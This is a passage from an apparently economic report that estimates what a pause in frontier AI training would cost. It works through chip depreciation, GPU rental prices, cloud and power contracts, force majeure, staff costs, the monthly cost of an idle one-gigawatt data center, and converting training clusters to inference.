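Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI do not publish comparable budgets, so their part of the estimate is based on chip counts. The low case uses their capacity at the end of 2025 and values an H100 equivalent at $1 an hour, slightly more than Epoch AI thinks Google pays for computing on its own chips. The high case doubles the capacity, since SpaceXAI's had nearly doubled by mid-2026, and uses $1.50 an hour, the top of the range Epoch AI assumes for Meta's cloud contracts.

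| Compute freed, $ million a month | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Scope 1: Anthropic alone | 160 | 550 |
| Scope 1: OpenAI alone | 200 | 700 |
| Scope 2: OpenAI | 2,100 | 3,100 |
| Scope 2: Anthropic | 1,700 | 2,400 |
| Scope 2: Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI | 1,200 | 5,200 |
| **Scope 2: all five** | **5,000** | **10,700** |

A scope 2 pause would free 15 to 25 times as much compute as a halt to OpenAI's final runs. Even in the low case, it would free about 3 million H100 equivalents, or roughly a fifth to a quarter of the AI compute operating worldwide at the end of 2025.

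Most of the gap between the two scope 2 totals comes from the three developers whose budgets are unknown. A better figure for Google alone would narrow it considerably. The definition of research matters less, at least on Anthropic's numbers, because exempting both safety work and AI-driven research would lower the totals by at most 18%, to about $4.1 billion and $8.8 billion. Exempting all the inference inside RL could lower them much further, but developers have not published how much of their compute this inference uses.

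The scope 1 figures are averages over a year, but final training runs are not spread evenly. A developer that did all its final training in three months would use four times the average during those months and nothing for the rest of the year. Stopping OpenAI in the middle of such a run could free $800 million of computing a month even on the low assumptions, whereas a pause between runs might free none.

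All of these amounts will soon be out of date because OpenAI's compute spending is reportedly tripling every year and Anthropic's quadrupling. If that growth continued for another year and research kept even half of the compute, a scope 2 pause would then free about $13 billion a month at these two companies alone.

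## How fast idle chips lose value

For a developer that owns its chips, depreciation is probably the largest cost of an idle cluster. It is also the most disputed, because it depends on how long a chip will be worth using. A developer that rents chips pays for depreciation indirectly, since the owner has to recover the loss through the rent.

### Straight-line depreciation

Most companies use the straight-line method, which spreads the price of a machine evenly over the time the owner expects to use it:

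*Monthly charge = (purchase price − salvage value) ÷ useful life in months*

*DumpsterCluster* (2026), a study of AI clusters built from second-hand chips, puts the price of a server with eight B200s, from the Nvidia generation after the H100 (Blackwell), at around $600,000. If the owner spreads that price evenly over five years and assumes no salvage value (the amount the server will fetch at the end), depreciation is $600,000 ÷ 60, or $10,000 a month.

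| Useful life | Monthly charge | Share of purchase price | Value in the accounts after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $16,700 | 2.8% | $200,000 |
| 4 years | $12,500 | 2.1% | $300,000 |
| 5 years | $10,000 | 1.7% | $360,000 |
| 6 years | $8,300 | 1.4% | $400,000 |

A company that assumes a server will last six years reports half the monthly depreciation cost of one that assumes three years for the same server at the same price.

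### The lives that companies use

In its annual report for the year to June 2026, Microsoft (2026) gives servers and network equipment a useful life of two to six years, or the lease term if shorter. The range is too wide to show what Microsoft assumes for AI chips. The company has since lengthened the useful life it assumes for its data center buildings from 15 years to 25, according to PYMNTS's *Microsoft Extends Data Center Lifespans to Soften AI Buildout Costs* (2026), but that does not affect the servers inside. Alphabet raised the useful life it assumes for its servers from four years to six in January 2023.

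In January 2025, Amazon and Meta changed their estimates of how long their servers last, in opposite directions. Hudson Labs' *Amazon Server and Networking Equipment Useful Life Changes* quotes filings in which Amazon cut the estimated life of some of its servers from six years to five. Amazon blamed the faster pace of technology, particularly in AI, and also wrote some equipment down early, according to the newsletter Behind the Balance Sheet. Meta raised its estimate for most of its servers to five and a half years, which reduced its 2025 depreciation by $2.92 billion and added $2.59 billion to its profit, according to figures Hudson Labs took from Meta's accounts. The two companies' new estimates are only half a year apart, and both cover ordinary servers as well as AI machines.

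CoreWeave rents out Nvidia chips and borrows against them. *The Second Contract* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that CoreWeave's lenders agreed to six years of straight-line depreciation with no salvage value. The major cloud providers use depreciation schedules of four to six years, according to the National Law Review.

### The dispute over those lives

Michael Burry, an investor known for betting against the US housing market before the 2008 crash, thinks these lives are much too long. In posts starting on November 11, 2025, he accused Microsoft, Meta, Alphabet, Amazon and Oracle of understating their depreciation by about $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. *The Useful Life Question* reports his estimate that this would lead Oracle to overstate its 2028 earnings by 26.9% and Meta by 20.8%. The $176 billion averages about $59 billion a year across the five companies, compared with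 the $38.5 billion of depreciation and similar charges that Microsoft alone recorded in its 2026 fiscal year.

Fortune (2026) reported a similar argument by Brightman, an investment manager. He contrasts AI hardware with steel mills and railroad tracks, which their owners wrote off over 40 to 45 years, and thinks even five or six years is too long a write-off period for chips.

Nvidia replied that its customers chose four to six years after seeing how long the chips lasted and how heavily they used them. CoreWeave pointed to its five-year customer contracts and to resale values of 95% for older chips such as the A100 and H100, according to Duprey (2026), in *Was Michael Burry Right About AI Stocks for the Wrong Reason?*. That resale figure is hard to believe, because in the same month second-hand sellers were offering one version of the A100, the chip before the H100, for 84% less than its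 original price. The 95% makes more sense as the rent CoreWeave got when it leased the chips out again.

Even if Burry is right about the accounts, the cost of a pause stays the same, because the accounts do not determine what a chip can earn. The relevant measure is economic depreciation, the fall in what an asset could earn or be sold for. A chip is worth the rent it can still bring in over its remaining life, minus running costs and discounted because the money comes later. That value usually falls each month, because there is one less month of rent to come and newer chips make the remaining months less valuable. It can also rise if rents go up enough. Apart from wear, an idle chip loses as much value as a busy one, but the busy one earns rent in the meantime.

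### Rents and resale prices in 2025 and 2026

In theCUBE's *Carmen Li, Silicon Data & Compute Exchange*, the founder of Silicon Data, which tracks chip prices, says that rents for every type of chip fell in 2025 and began rising in January 2026. Parameter attributes the rise in H100 rents to a general shortage of capacity. B200 rents rose much faster, and the investor Tunguz noticed that they tended to jump around major model releases.

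In June, traders on the prediction market Kalshi doubted that the B200's rental price would return to its May 30 peak, according to TechNews' *輝達 B200 租賃報價回落 Kalshi 交易員：難回前高* (2026). By September, the price had passed that peak. 정 (2026) reported in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* that companies unable to get enough Blackwell or newer Rubin chips were turning back to the H100.

| Rent per chip per hour | H100 | B200 |
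|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | $1.70 | – |
| Spring 2026 | $2.35 | $2.31, rising to $4.95 |
| May 30, 2026 | – | $6.11 |
| Early August 2026 | $2.69 | – |
| September 7, 2026 | $3.28 | $6.75 |
| Mid-October 2026 | $2.74 | – |
| November 28, 2026 | – | $9.52 |

The B200 prices up to September all come from Ornn, a marketplace for computing time, so they can be compared. The later figures come from other measures, which can differ a lot. In mid-October, for example, the H100 cost $2.74 an hour in an index of actual transactions, but the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026).

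These prices show that scarcity has held up the value of older chips. The H100 came out in 2022, and by the autumn of 2026 it rented for well over its price of a year before. But older chips have lost ground to newer ones. In early March, the H200, an improved H100, rented for 28 cents an hour less than the B200, or about 88% of its price. By September, the H200 rented for 68% of the B200's price and the H100 for 49%. The shortage raised rents for all chips, which hid the obsolescence of the older ones. If the shortage ended, owners of older chips would lose that support and still face the wider price gap with newer chips.

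A used B200 was worth 158% of its launch price about a year after the first deliveries, according to Silicon Data figures reported in 金融界's *新数据显示英伟达B200二手残值达首发价158%，直线折旧在AI加速器市场明显失效* (2026). Used A100s and H100s were also worth far more than straight-line depreciation over three or five years would suggest. A premium like the B200's could disappear quickly, though. If the price fell back to its launch level over a year, the owner would lose an average of 4.8% of the launch price each month.

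*DumpsterCluster* tracks prices over a longer period, using eBay listings. By March 2026, an A100 with 40 gigabytes of memory cost $1,900 after 70 months, 84.2% below its original price. The V100, from the previous generation, cost $60 after 94 months, down 99.4%. On average, the A100 had lost 1.2% of its original price a month and the V100 1.1%, both less than the monthly depreciation on a six-year schedule. The chips lost a larger share of their remaining value each month as they aged, so a chip may keep much of its value for several years and then lose most of what remains.

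But few owners of large clusters could sell at such prices. Loan agreements at CoreWeave and two similar companies, IREN and Nscale, exclude GPU servers from the equipment the companies may sell in the ordinary course of business. An organized market for used H100s and A100s opened only in July 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Compute Exchange opens secondary market for used Nvidia H100 and A100 GPUs* (2026). A cluster is also harder to value than a single card. Its value depends on how well it is running and whether the team that knows its quirks is still there (McNulty, *Nobody knows what a used GPU cluster is worth*, 2026). So for most developers, future rents are a better guide than resale prices to what their machines are worth.

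### What long contracts imply about future rents

Short-term rental prices for chips look too high to last. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) estimates that a $3 million rack of 72 Nvidia chips would pay for itself in about a year at the on-demand rental prices of October 2025. A return that quick should attract new supply until prices fall.

Customers who commit for longer pay much less. In *Adding It Up*, Cape Fear Advisors (2026) reports that contracts lasting three to six months bring in about $40 million a year per megawatt of computing capacity, while those of five years or more bring in between $9.7 million and $18.7 million.

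Part of this discount presumably reflects an expectation that rents will fall. If rent starts at *R* and falls by a fraction *d* each month, the total over *n* months is:

*R* × (1 − (1 − *d*)^*n*) ÷ *d*

Contract prices imply that rents will fall by 3% to 7% a month, assuming that a five-year contract pays the same in total as a series of short ones. This range probably overstates the decline, because chip owners also accept lower rents in return for guaranteed income and easier borrowing, and some of the contracts may predate the 2026 rise in rents. The 3% figure is therefore more useful. If rents fell at that rate over a chip's five-year life, the chip would lose 36% of its initial value in the first year and less than 9% in the last. Straight-line depreciation would then overstate the value of young chips, although the A100's resale price suggests a slower initial decline.

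### The fall in AI shares in autumn 2026

AI shares fell sharply in the autumn. At the end of November, Phillips (2026) reported in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* that chip rents had risen over 2026 as a whole while the price of AI services had fallen. He added that customers' usage had surged but their spending had slowed sharply because of the price cuts. If operators earn less from each chip while paying more to rent it, they will eventually stop renting or bid less.

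The expensive end of the market already showed signs of this. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden surplus in the preceding weeks. SpaceX cut its rents for Blackwell chips from $15.50 to about $11 as Anthropic returned some of them, according to *AI: SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine* (Parekh, 2026).

But rents for older chips had not followed share prices down by late November. In the week to November 28, rents rose for the H100, H200 and B200 and fell only for the newer B300, by 5.7%, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). One week is too short to show a trend, and a surplus of the newest chips could still lower rents for the rest. So far, the fall in share prices has weakened the case that scarcity will last, but it has not removed the premium on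 older machines.

### What switching off preserves

Switching a chip off reduces wear but doesn't stop it from becoming obsolete, and wear seems to be the smaller problem. Jean Zay, a French supercomputer, keeps its GPUs busy 85% to 94% of the time for five or six years and then uses them more lightly for several more, according to *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (2026). Chips used this way can physically last longer than most of the useful lives that companies assume in their accounts.

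Chips may fail more often in frontier clusters. McNulty gives a failure rate of about 9% a year, citing Meta's report on training Llama 3. If every failure destroyed a chip and shutting down prevented all failures, shutting down for a month would save about 0.75% of the cluster's current value. The real saving is likely to be much smaller, because operators can repair or restart many failed machines.

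The wear a chip avoids by sitting idle for a month is also worth little. Suppose a chip would wear out after five years of use, so that idling it for a month now adds a month at the end of its life. If rents fall by 3% a month, the owner would gain only 16 cents in five years for each dollar of rent given up now.

### How a pause could change the rate

A scope 1 pause would probably have little effect on chip prices, but a scope 2 pause could sharply lower chip rents unless demand for inference grew enough to use the idle chips.

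Rents could then fall a long way before owners switched machines off, since almost any rent is better than none. An H100 draws up to 700 watts when working and about 59 when idle, according to *Measured from the feed* (2026). At an assumed 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the extra electricity costs about 6 cents an hour. Even with cooling and customer support added, the total would be far below the $2.74 an hour that an H100 rented for in October.

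How much value a chip loses in a pause depends mainly on how long rents stay low. A chip whose rents fall by 3% a month earns about 28 times its first month's rent over five years. If a pause halved rents for six months and they then returned to their previous path, the chip would lose 10% of those lifetime earnings. If rents halved permanently, it would lose 50%, and buyers would take most of that loss off its price as soon as they believed the fall was permanent. An estimate of the pause's cost should count the temporary part of a fall in rents once, as lower earnings from other work, and include only the lasting part in depreciation.

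A pause could also slow obsolescence. Developers that were not training would order fewer new chips, and Nvidia might take longer to develop the next generation. If rents stayed level for six months before resuming their usual decline, the chip's lifetime earnings would rise by 18%. If rents halved during those six months but then returned to their starting level, the chip would still earn 7% more than without the pause. A short pause is unlikely to have either result, because chipmakers would keep delivering existing orders, while rents could fall within weeks. Slower obsolescence is more plausible in a pause lasting years.

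Demand for older chips could also survive without new frontier models. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* argues that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, keep older GPUs useful. It finds that the cheapest ones complete a task for about a fifth of the cost of a comparable closed model. Ornn sells data on GPU prices, and its lowest cost estimates assume the machines are always busy, which would be hard to achieve in a glut. But if model releases caused the jumps in rent that Tunguz noticed around them, a pause would remove one of the things that have kept rents high.

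Under scope 3, the resale value of chips would depend on how long buyers expected the shutdown to last.

### A range for the monthly loss

A defensible estimate is that chips lose 1.4% to 2.8% of their purchase price each month, with 2% as a middle figure. Straight-line depreciation gives 1.4% a month if a chip lasts six years, 2% if it lasts about four, and 2.8% if it lasts three. *Measured from the feed* assumes that a GPU lasts three to seven years, which gives almost the same range. Second-hand prices for the A100 and V100 would support a rate nearer 1%, but they come from a period of shortage. The discount on long contracts could support a rate of 3% or more in a chip's early years, but only if the whole discount is treated as a forecast of falling rents.

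The upper half of the range suits a cluster of new chips bought at 2026 prices, because its owner paid scarcity prices and would lose the most if the scarcity ended. If rents collapsed and stayed low, losses could exceed the range, perhaps reaching half the chips' value within a few months. Otherwise, at Lee's assumed price of $35,000 per chip, a gigawatt of H100s would lose between $370 million and $740 million a month.

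## What leases, power contracts and staff cost while machines are idle

Anthropic rents nearly everything it uses, so rent would be its main bill for idle machines. It spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, but by the end of June it had signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started (Global Data Center Hub, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*, 2026). The company may own more in future, since the same filing includes plans for its own data centers (Forlini, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, 2026). Much less is public about OpenAI's contracts. It filed for its stock-market listing confidentially (CBS News, *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*), and by late October Parekh expected the listing in 2027.

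### Contracts that charge for unused machines

A take-or-pay contract requires the buyer to pay for an agreed quantity, whether or not the buyer uses it all. A developer that has signed for $100 million of computing a month and uses only $30 million still pays $100 million. Natural gas suppliers have long used such contracts, and they often let a buyer collect the unused gas later. That doesn't work as well for computing, because nobody can store an unused GPU-hour.

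Anthropic has committed to pay three cloud providers at least $276.2 billion, with $121.3 billion going to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $44.9 billion to Microsoft, according to Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*. Payments come due as the providers deliver the capacity, whether or not Anthropic uses it, so a delay in opening a data center also delays payment. If Anthropic stopped training, the providers would keep delivering new machines, and the bill would grow throughout the pause.

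The bill for leases and contracts would grow quickly. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that the company's purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing, came to $900.9 billion in the November amendment to its filing. Of that, $70.7 billion is due in the 12 months after September 30, an average of $5.9 billion a month, compared with the $3.3 billion a month the company was spending in the third quarter. Obligations up to the end of 2030 come to $451.6 billion, or about $8.9 billion a month.

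Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's cash at $131 billion, enough to pay nearly two years of these bills at the first year's rate even with no revenue. But the company's income is much less certain than its costs. Many of its customers can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). In June, Anthropic had only about $10.8 billion of contracted future revenue. Its compute costs did not rise and fall with demand in the first half of 2026 (Zinner 2026, *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*). This helped the company while revenue was growing, but would hurt it if a pause drove customers away.

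Some contracts are much easier to leave. Anthropic's agreement with SpaceX runs through May 2029 at $1.25 billion a month, but either side may end it on 90 days' notice, according to a SpaceX filing quoted by Willison (2026). Although the contract is nominally worth $45 billion, Anthropic would owe only about $3.75 billion more if it gave notice on the first day of a pause. It would also lose the machines, which matters if it hopes to resume training. SpaceX could also give notice and lease the capacity to someone else while Anthropic waited for the pause to end.

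The chip-rental company CoreWeave gives its customers less freedom. Its take-or-pay contracts now mostly run for five or six years, according to *CoreWeave 2026 Compute Capacity Sold Out*. CoreWeave (2026) reported a backlog of about $104 billion at the end of June, which is the revenue it expects from committed customers if it delivers the service. Nvidia has agreed to pay for capacity that CoreWeave cannot sell, under a $6.3 billion arrangement that lasts until April 2032, according to Sacra's *Nvidia backstop fuels CoreWeave expansion*. That amount is about 6% of the backlog, so it would cover a few lost customers but not a general collapse in demand.

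The contracts behind one cluster can end at very different times. *Economics of the AI Build-Out* (Burch 2025) reports that leases on new data centers lasted seven years on average in 2025. Some of Anthropic's power contracts run for 20 years, while its chip leases run for five. During a long pause, a developer could wait for its chip leases to expire and still have 15 years of power to pay for. Cloud providers face the same problem with buildings. Oracle's quarterly report for November 2025 listed $248 billion of leases that had not yet started, nearly all for data centers and with terms of 15 to 19 years. If Oracle's customers left at the end of shorter contracts, Oracle would still owe the rent.

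### Would a government order cancel the rent?

A developer that wanted to stop paying might invoke a force majeure clause or a change-in-law clause. The first excuses a party when an event outside its control, such as a war or a flood, prevents it from doing what it promised. The second determines who bears the cost when a new law makes the contract illegal or more expensive to carry out.

A force majeure clause would probably help a developer very little under scope 2, where all frontier developers stop research training but may still run existing models. The developer promised to pay its cloud provider, and a ban on training does not prevent it from paying. Many contracts exclude payments from the clause for this reason. American courts also tend to read these clauses narrowly. In *Kel Kim v. Central Markets* (1987), New York's highest court held that a clause ordinarily excuses a party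 only if it specifically includes the event that prevented performance. A contract that mentions government orders would therefore give a developer a better argument than one that mentions only natural disasters.

A pandemic case suggests how a court might divide the loss. Illinois had closed restaurant dining rooms, and one restaurant's lease excused it when government orders hindered its performance. In *In re Hitz Restaurant Group* (2020), a bankruptcy court reduced the rent but did not cancel it, because the restaurant could still use its kitchen for takeout. The kitchen took up about a quarter of the space, so the restaurant owed at least a quarter of the rent. A developer under a scope 2 order would have a weaker case, since it could use all its machines for inference. Inference might earn less than the rent, but courts rarely treat a bad market as force majeure.

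Under scope 3, operators would have to switch off all large data centers, so cloud providers could not deliver the capacity they had promised. Anthropic's minimum payments to the three clouds fall due only as they deliver capacity, so Anthropic would have a much stronger case for not paying. The providers would then bear the cost while still owing money to their own landlords and lenders. CoreWeave could not absorb much of it. Its adjusted operating income in the second quarter of 2026 was only 5% of revenue, and it made a loss after paying interest.

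A US order has already disrupted one frontier developer's business. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to obtain a license before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models (Woodward and Rogoyski, *Sovereign by necessity?*, 2026). The company could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it disabled the models for everyone. International access to the more widely used model returned on July 1. Businesses that relied on the models lost them without warning and had no contractual remedy.

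Anthropic would have had a poor excuse for not paying its suppliers, because the order restricted who could use two models but left the company free to use the machines for other work. The order also ended in less than three weeks, while the 90-day notice period in the SpaceX contract would have run until September. A short order might cut a developer's revenue sharply without lasting long enough to release it from any of its obligations.

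A voluntary pause would almost certainly not count as force majeure, even if several developers agreed to it together, because they would have chosen it. The answer is less clear if they agreed under the threat of legislation. A supplier could argue that the pause was still a choice, and the developers could reply that refusing would only have brought a mandatory pause sooner. Developers that are willing to stop therefore have some reason to prefer a binding law to a voluntary commitment, particularly if the law itself suspends minimum payments. Such a law would protect them at the expense of the companies that rent them machines.

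### Electricity

Electricity is the largest running cost that a developer can cut by switching off its machines. Epoch AI models a site that has one gigawatt of computing equipment and pays 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, the average industrial price in the states where data centers are concentrated. The equipment draws 71% of its maximum power on average, and cooling and other overheads add 14%. The site therefore uses about 590 million kilowatt-hours a month, which cost $49 million. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* reports a much higher estimate by the analyst Stacy Rasgon, $1.3 billion a year or about $110 million a month. That estimate assumes a price of 15 cents per kilowatt-hour and a site running at full power all year.

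Part of the power bill remains when the machines stop. As Newkirk and colleagues explain, utilities charge one fee for capacity and another for each kilowatt-hour. The capacity fee pays for the power plants and lines needed to meet the customer's highest demand. Utilities commonly base it on the customer's peak demand each month, so a data center that shuts down on the tenth may still owe the full capacity fee for that month.

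Regulators have also approved minimum demand charges, which a large customer owes even if it draws little or no power. These charges are meant to protect other customers and the utility's shareholders, who might otherwise have to pay for lines and power plants built for a data center that then closes. In July 2025, Ohio's regulator approved a tariff for the utility AEP Ohio that requires new data centers larger than 25 megawatts to pay for at least 85% of the capacity they have reserved. The obligation lasts for up to 12 years, including a four-year ramp-up to full demand, and data centers that leave early owe an exit fee.

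Virginia's regulator approved similar terms for Dominion in November 2025. From January 2027, customers with steady demand of 25 megawatts or more must sign 14-year contracts. They must pay for at least 85% of their contracted transmission and distribution capacity and 60% of their contracted generating capacity. Neither tariff makes an exception for customers that stop training AI models.

Suppose the $49 million monthly bill consists of $15 million for power lines, $10 million for generating capacity and $24 million for energy. This split is invented. Under Dominion's minimums, a site that shut down completely would still owe 85% of the $15 million and 60% of the $10 million, or about $19 million in total. It would save $30 million, a little over 60% of the bill. AEP Ohio delivers power, but its customers buy the electricity from other suppliers. The same site would owe AEP Ohio nearly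 $13 million for the lines, and would owe its supplier whatever their contract required.

A developer that expects to resume soon might leave its servers on, and they would still use substantial power while idle. Each idle H100 draws 59 watts, and the server's processors, memory, fans and network cards draw more. Newkirk and colleagues put the maximum power of a server with eight H100s at 8.5 kilowatts, of which the H100s account for 5.6. If the other parts use between half and all of their 2.9 kilowatts while the H100s are idle, the server draws 1.9 to 3.4 kilowatts, or 26% to 46% of the 7.3 kilowatts it averages during training.

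Some developers buy power directly from a wind farm or another generator at a fixed price for many years. If the contract lets the developer resell the power, an idle month costs only the difference between the fixed price and the market price. On 590 million kilowatt-hours, the developer would lose about $12 million if the market price were two cents below the fixed price, and would profit if it were above. Under scope 3, so many data centers would stop buying power at once that electricity prices might fall sharply in regions where data centers are concentrated.

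Owners that generate power on site save even less when their data centers are idle. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite an estimate that about 30% of planned US data centers are expected to use on-site power. In their model of a 100-megawatt site, doubling the price of gas turbines reduces the site's value by $168 million, while doubling the price of gas reduces it by only $20 million. The gas figure is small partly because the turbines in the model run only until the site gets a grid connection. Still, an owner that shuts down such a site saves the cost of gas but keeps paying for the turbines. The owner can sell the power elsewhere only if the site is connected to the grid.

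### Staff

The people who run a data center cost very little by comparison. Rasgon estimates that a 20-gigawatt complex needs only 8 to 10 people. That is hard to believe, since keeping a single post staffed around the clock takes at least four people working normal hours, and a large site needs technicians, electricians and security guards on every shift. But even 1,000 people costing $200,000 each a year would add only $17 million a month. Many of them would have to stay during a pause, because cooling systems, batteries and fire protection need attention even when the servers are off, and someone has to switch the servers back on.

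Researchers are far more expensive. The Wall Street Journal reported at the end of 2025 that OpenAI's stock-based pay averaged about $1.5 million for each of its roughly 4,000 employees. That is $6 billion a year, or $500 million a month, compared with about $670 million a month that OpenAI spent on research compute in 2025. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an earlier study of frontier models that found a similar ratio, with research staff making up a quarter to half of development costs and accelerators half to two-thirds. Compute spending has grown so fast since then that the share going to staff has probably fallen.

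A developer would probably keep its researchers during a pause of a few months. In a scope 1 pause, where only one company stops its largest training runs, its rivals would be eager to hire them. Even if every developer paused, any that dismissed a team would have to rebuild it before training could resume. Woodward and Rogoyski say that money alone does not buy the know-how of the leading companies. They also cite an 89% fall since 2017 in the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States, which would make replacements harder to find. Dismissing researchers would also save the company less cash than their total pay, because so much of it is in shares.

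Staff who train models would have plenty of other work during a pause, such as making existing models cheaper to run, testing them for dangerous behavior, preparing data for later training or helping customers use them. The pause would then cost only the difference in value between their old work and their new work. Suppose that half of OpenAI's $500 million a month goes to people who train models and that their new work is worth half as much as the old. The pause would then waste $125 million a month. This estimate depends more on judgment than accounting, since some researchers might do more valuable work on safety than they did on training.

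Companies would have less reason to keep all their staff through a pause that lasts for years. If no company may train frontier models, the skill of training them loses much of its market value. Some researchers would quit, perhaps to work in countries or companies outside the agreement.

### One idle gigawatt for one month

Woodward and Rogoyski put the construction cost of a one-gigawatt AI data center at close to $40 billion. Other estimates vary partly because people measure a gigawatt in different ways. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* gives a typical cost of $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, of which $30 billion is for computing hardware. A gigawatt of total site power costs nearer $30 billion, because cooling and other overheads leave less power for servers. Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Data Centers Could Cost $47 Billion Per Gigawatt* gives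 the highest of these estimates, for a site with Nvidia's newer chips.

The example below follows Epoch AI in assigning 68% of each construction cost to computing equipment. In the middle case, that means $27.3 billion for equipment and $12.7 billion for the buildings, electrical systems and land. For simplicity, the example assumes that all the equipment loses value at the rates estimated earlier for chips, although cables and network switches may last longer. It also assumes that the buildings last between 15 and 25 years, the two figures that Microsoft has used in its accounts.

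Money tied up in the site has a cost even if the owner did not borrow it, because it could have earned a return elsewhere. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate this cost of capital at about 6% a year after inflation for large technology companies, while Newkirk and colleagues use 7% in their main case. The high case uses 9%, the interest rate on $42 billion of notes that cover Anthropic's chip rent, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). Interest on the notes compounds instead of being paid in cash, so an idle month would add about $315 million to the debt if the full $42 billion were outstanding.

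Upkeep and staffing are rough assumptions. They could be wrong by half without changing the result very much.

| Assumption | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction cost | $30 billion | $40 billion | $47 billion |
| Equipment's loss of value, per month | 1.4% | 2% | 2.8% |
| Life of buildings | 25 years | 20 years | 15 years |
| Cost of capital, per year | 6% | 7% | 9% |
| Upkeep, per year, as a share of construction cost | 0.5% | 1% | 2% |
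| Site staff | 200 at $120,000 | 500 at $150,000 | 1,000 at $200,000 |

Running the site costs $43 million in electricity in the low case, $49 million in the middle case, from Epoch AI's model, and $110 million in the high case, from Rasgon's estimate. The low case leaves out the extra 14% for overheads because its gigawatt already includes them.

The owner's savings depend on its power contract and on whether it switches everything off. The low case assumes a full shutdown and no minimum demand charge, which saves 90% of the power bill. The middle case assumes a full shutdown under Dominion's terms. In the high case, the owner leaves the servers idling so that training can resume quickly, and saves only 30%.

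| $ million for one month | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment's loss of value | 286 | 545 | 897 |
| Buildings' loss of value | 32 | 53 | 83 |
| Cost of capital | 150 | 233 | 353 |
| Electricity when running | 43 | 49 | 110 |
| Upkeep | 13 | 33 | 78 |
| Site staff | 2 | 6 | 17 |
| **Carrying cost** | **526** | **919** | **1,538** |
| Avoidable electricity | −39 | −30 | −33 |
| **Cost while idle** | **487** | **889** | **1,505** |

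An idle gigawatt therefore costs its owner roughly $500 million to $1.5 billion a month, with a middle estimate of about $900 million. Switching the equipment off saves between 2% and 7% of the carrying cost. Most of the uncertainty comes from how fast the equipment loses value. In the middle case, raising that rate from 1.4% to 2.8% a month would add about $380 million a month, whereas raising the cost of capital from 6% to 9% would add $100 million.

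Epoch AI's own model gives a total of $8.5 billion a year for a gigawatt, or about $710 million a month, including electricity. It is lower than the middle case mainly because of how it treats the cost of capital. Epoch AI multiplies the purchase price by a capital recovery factor, which gives the equal yearly payment that would repay the price with interest:

*Capital recovery factor = r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)^−n)*

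Here *r* is the yearly cost of capital and *n* is the life in years. Epoch AI uses a factor of 0.24 for servers, so each $100 spent on them costs $24 a year. A rate of 6.4% over five years would give that factor. The example above instead charges a full month's return on the price of a brand-new site. That charge shrinks as the site ages, and halfway through the site's life the total would be closer to Epoch AI's. In Epoch AI's model, the yearly cost rises to about $13 billion (about $1.1 billion a month) if the equipment lasts three years and falls to $7 billion (about $580 million a month) if it lasts seven.

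The middle figure is also about twice the $450 million a month that the Carnegie model implies for opening a gigawatt site a year late. One would expect it to be higher, because the chips in a paused site are already installed and losing value.

The owner has to pay only part of the monthly cost in cash. In the middle case, nearly $600 million is loss of value, which involves no payment. The owner pays the remaining $290 million or so in cash if it borrowed the whole construction cost, and less if it used its own money. A company such as Google could therefore leave a gigawatt idle for several months without running short of cash, though it would lose just as much value. A tenant, however, has to pay its full rent in cash.

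That rent already includes the owner's costs. At the prices Cape Fear Advisors reported for contracts of five years or more, a gigawatt rents for between $810 million and $1.56 billion a month. The rent covers the owner's depreciation, interest, upkeep and usually electricity, and the rest is profit. Suppose a developer pays $1 billion a month for the site in the middle case and leaves it idle. The developer loses $1 billion a month, but the owner makes $111 million after costs of $889 million, so their combined loss is $889 million. Adding the rent to the owner's costs would give $1.89 billion, more than twice the true amount.

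A tenant whose rent includes power would gain nothing by switching the machines off, because the $30 million saved on electricity would go to the owner.

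## How much of the freed capacity inference could absorb

Switching off an idle data center saves little, so the obvious alternative is to use it for inference. Converting the machines is fairly easy, but finding enough paying customers is harder, especially if several developers start looking in the same month.

### Turning a training cluster into an inference service

According to *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025), a company needs computing resources, a model's parameters, and orchestration software that assigns requests to machines in order to sell inference. A frontier developer already has all of these. To switch its chips from training to inference, it would save the state of the training run so that the run could resume later, then copy a finished model onto each group of chips.

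A copy of a large model takes up little of the memory in the machines that run it. Kimi K2.6, a Chinese open-weight model with a trillion parameters, takes up 500 gigabytes when compressed, according to Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026). A rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips has 13,400 gigabytes of fast memory, so one copy fills less than 4% of it. Much of the rest can hold data for conversations in progress.

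The rack answers a request in two stages. The first, prefill, processes the whole prompt at once and stores the intermediate results in a cache. The second, decoding, writes the answer one token (a piece of text a few characters long) at a time. For every new token, the chips have to read the model's parameters and the cache from memory again. Prefill speed therefore depends mainly on how fast the chips calculate, while decoding speed depends mainly on how fast they read memory.

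One reading of the parameters serves every user in the batch, which makes a full rack much cheaper per token than a half-empty one. For prompts of 8,000 tokens and answers of 1,000, Epoch AI's simplified model gives the time to answer a batch of *B* users:

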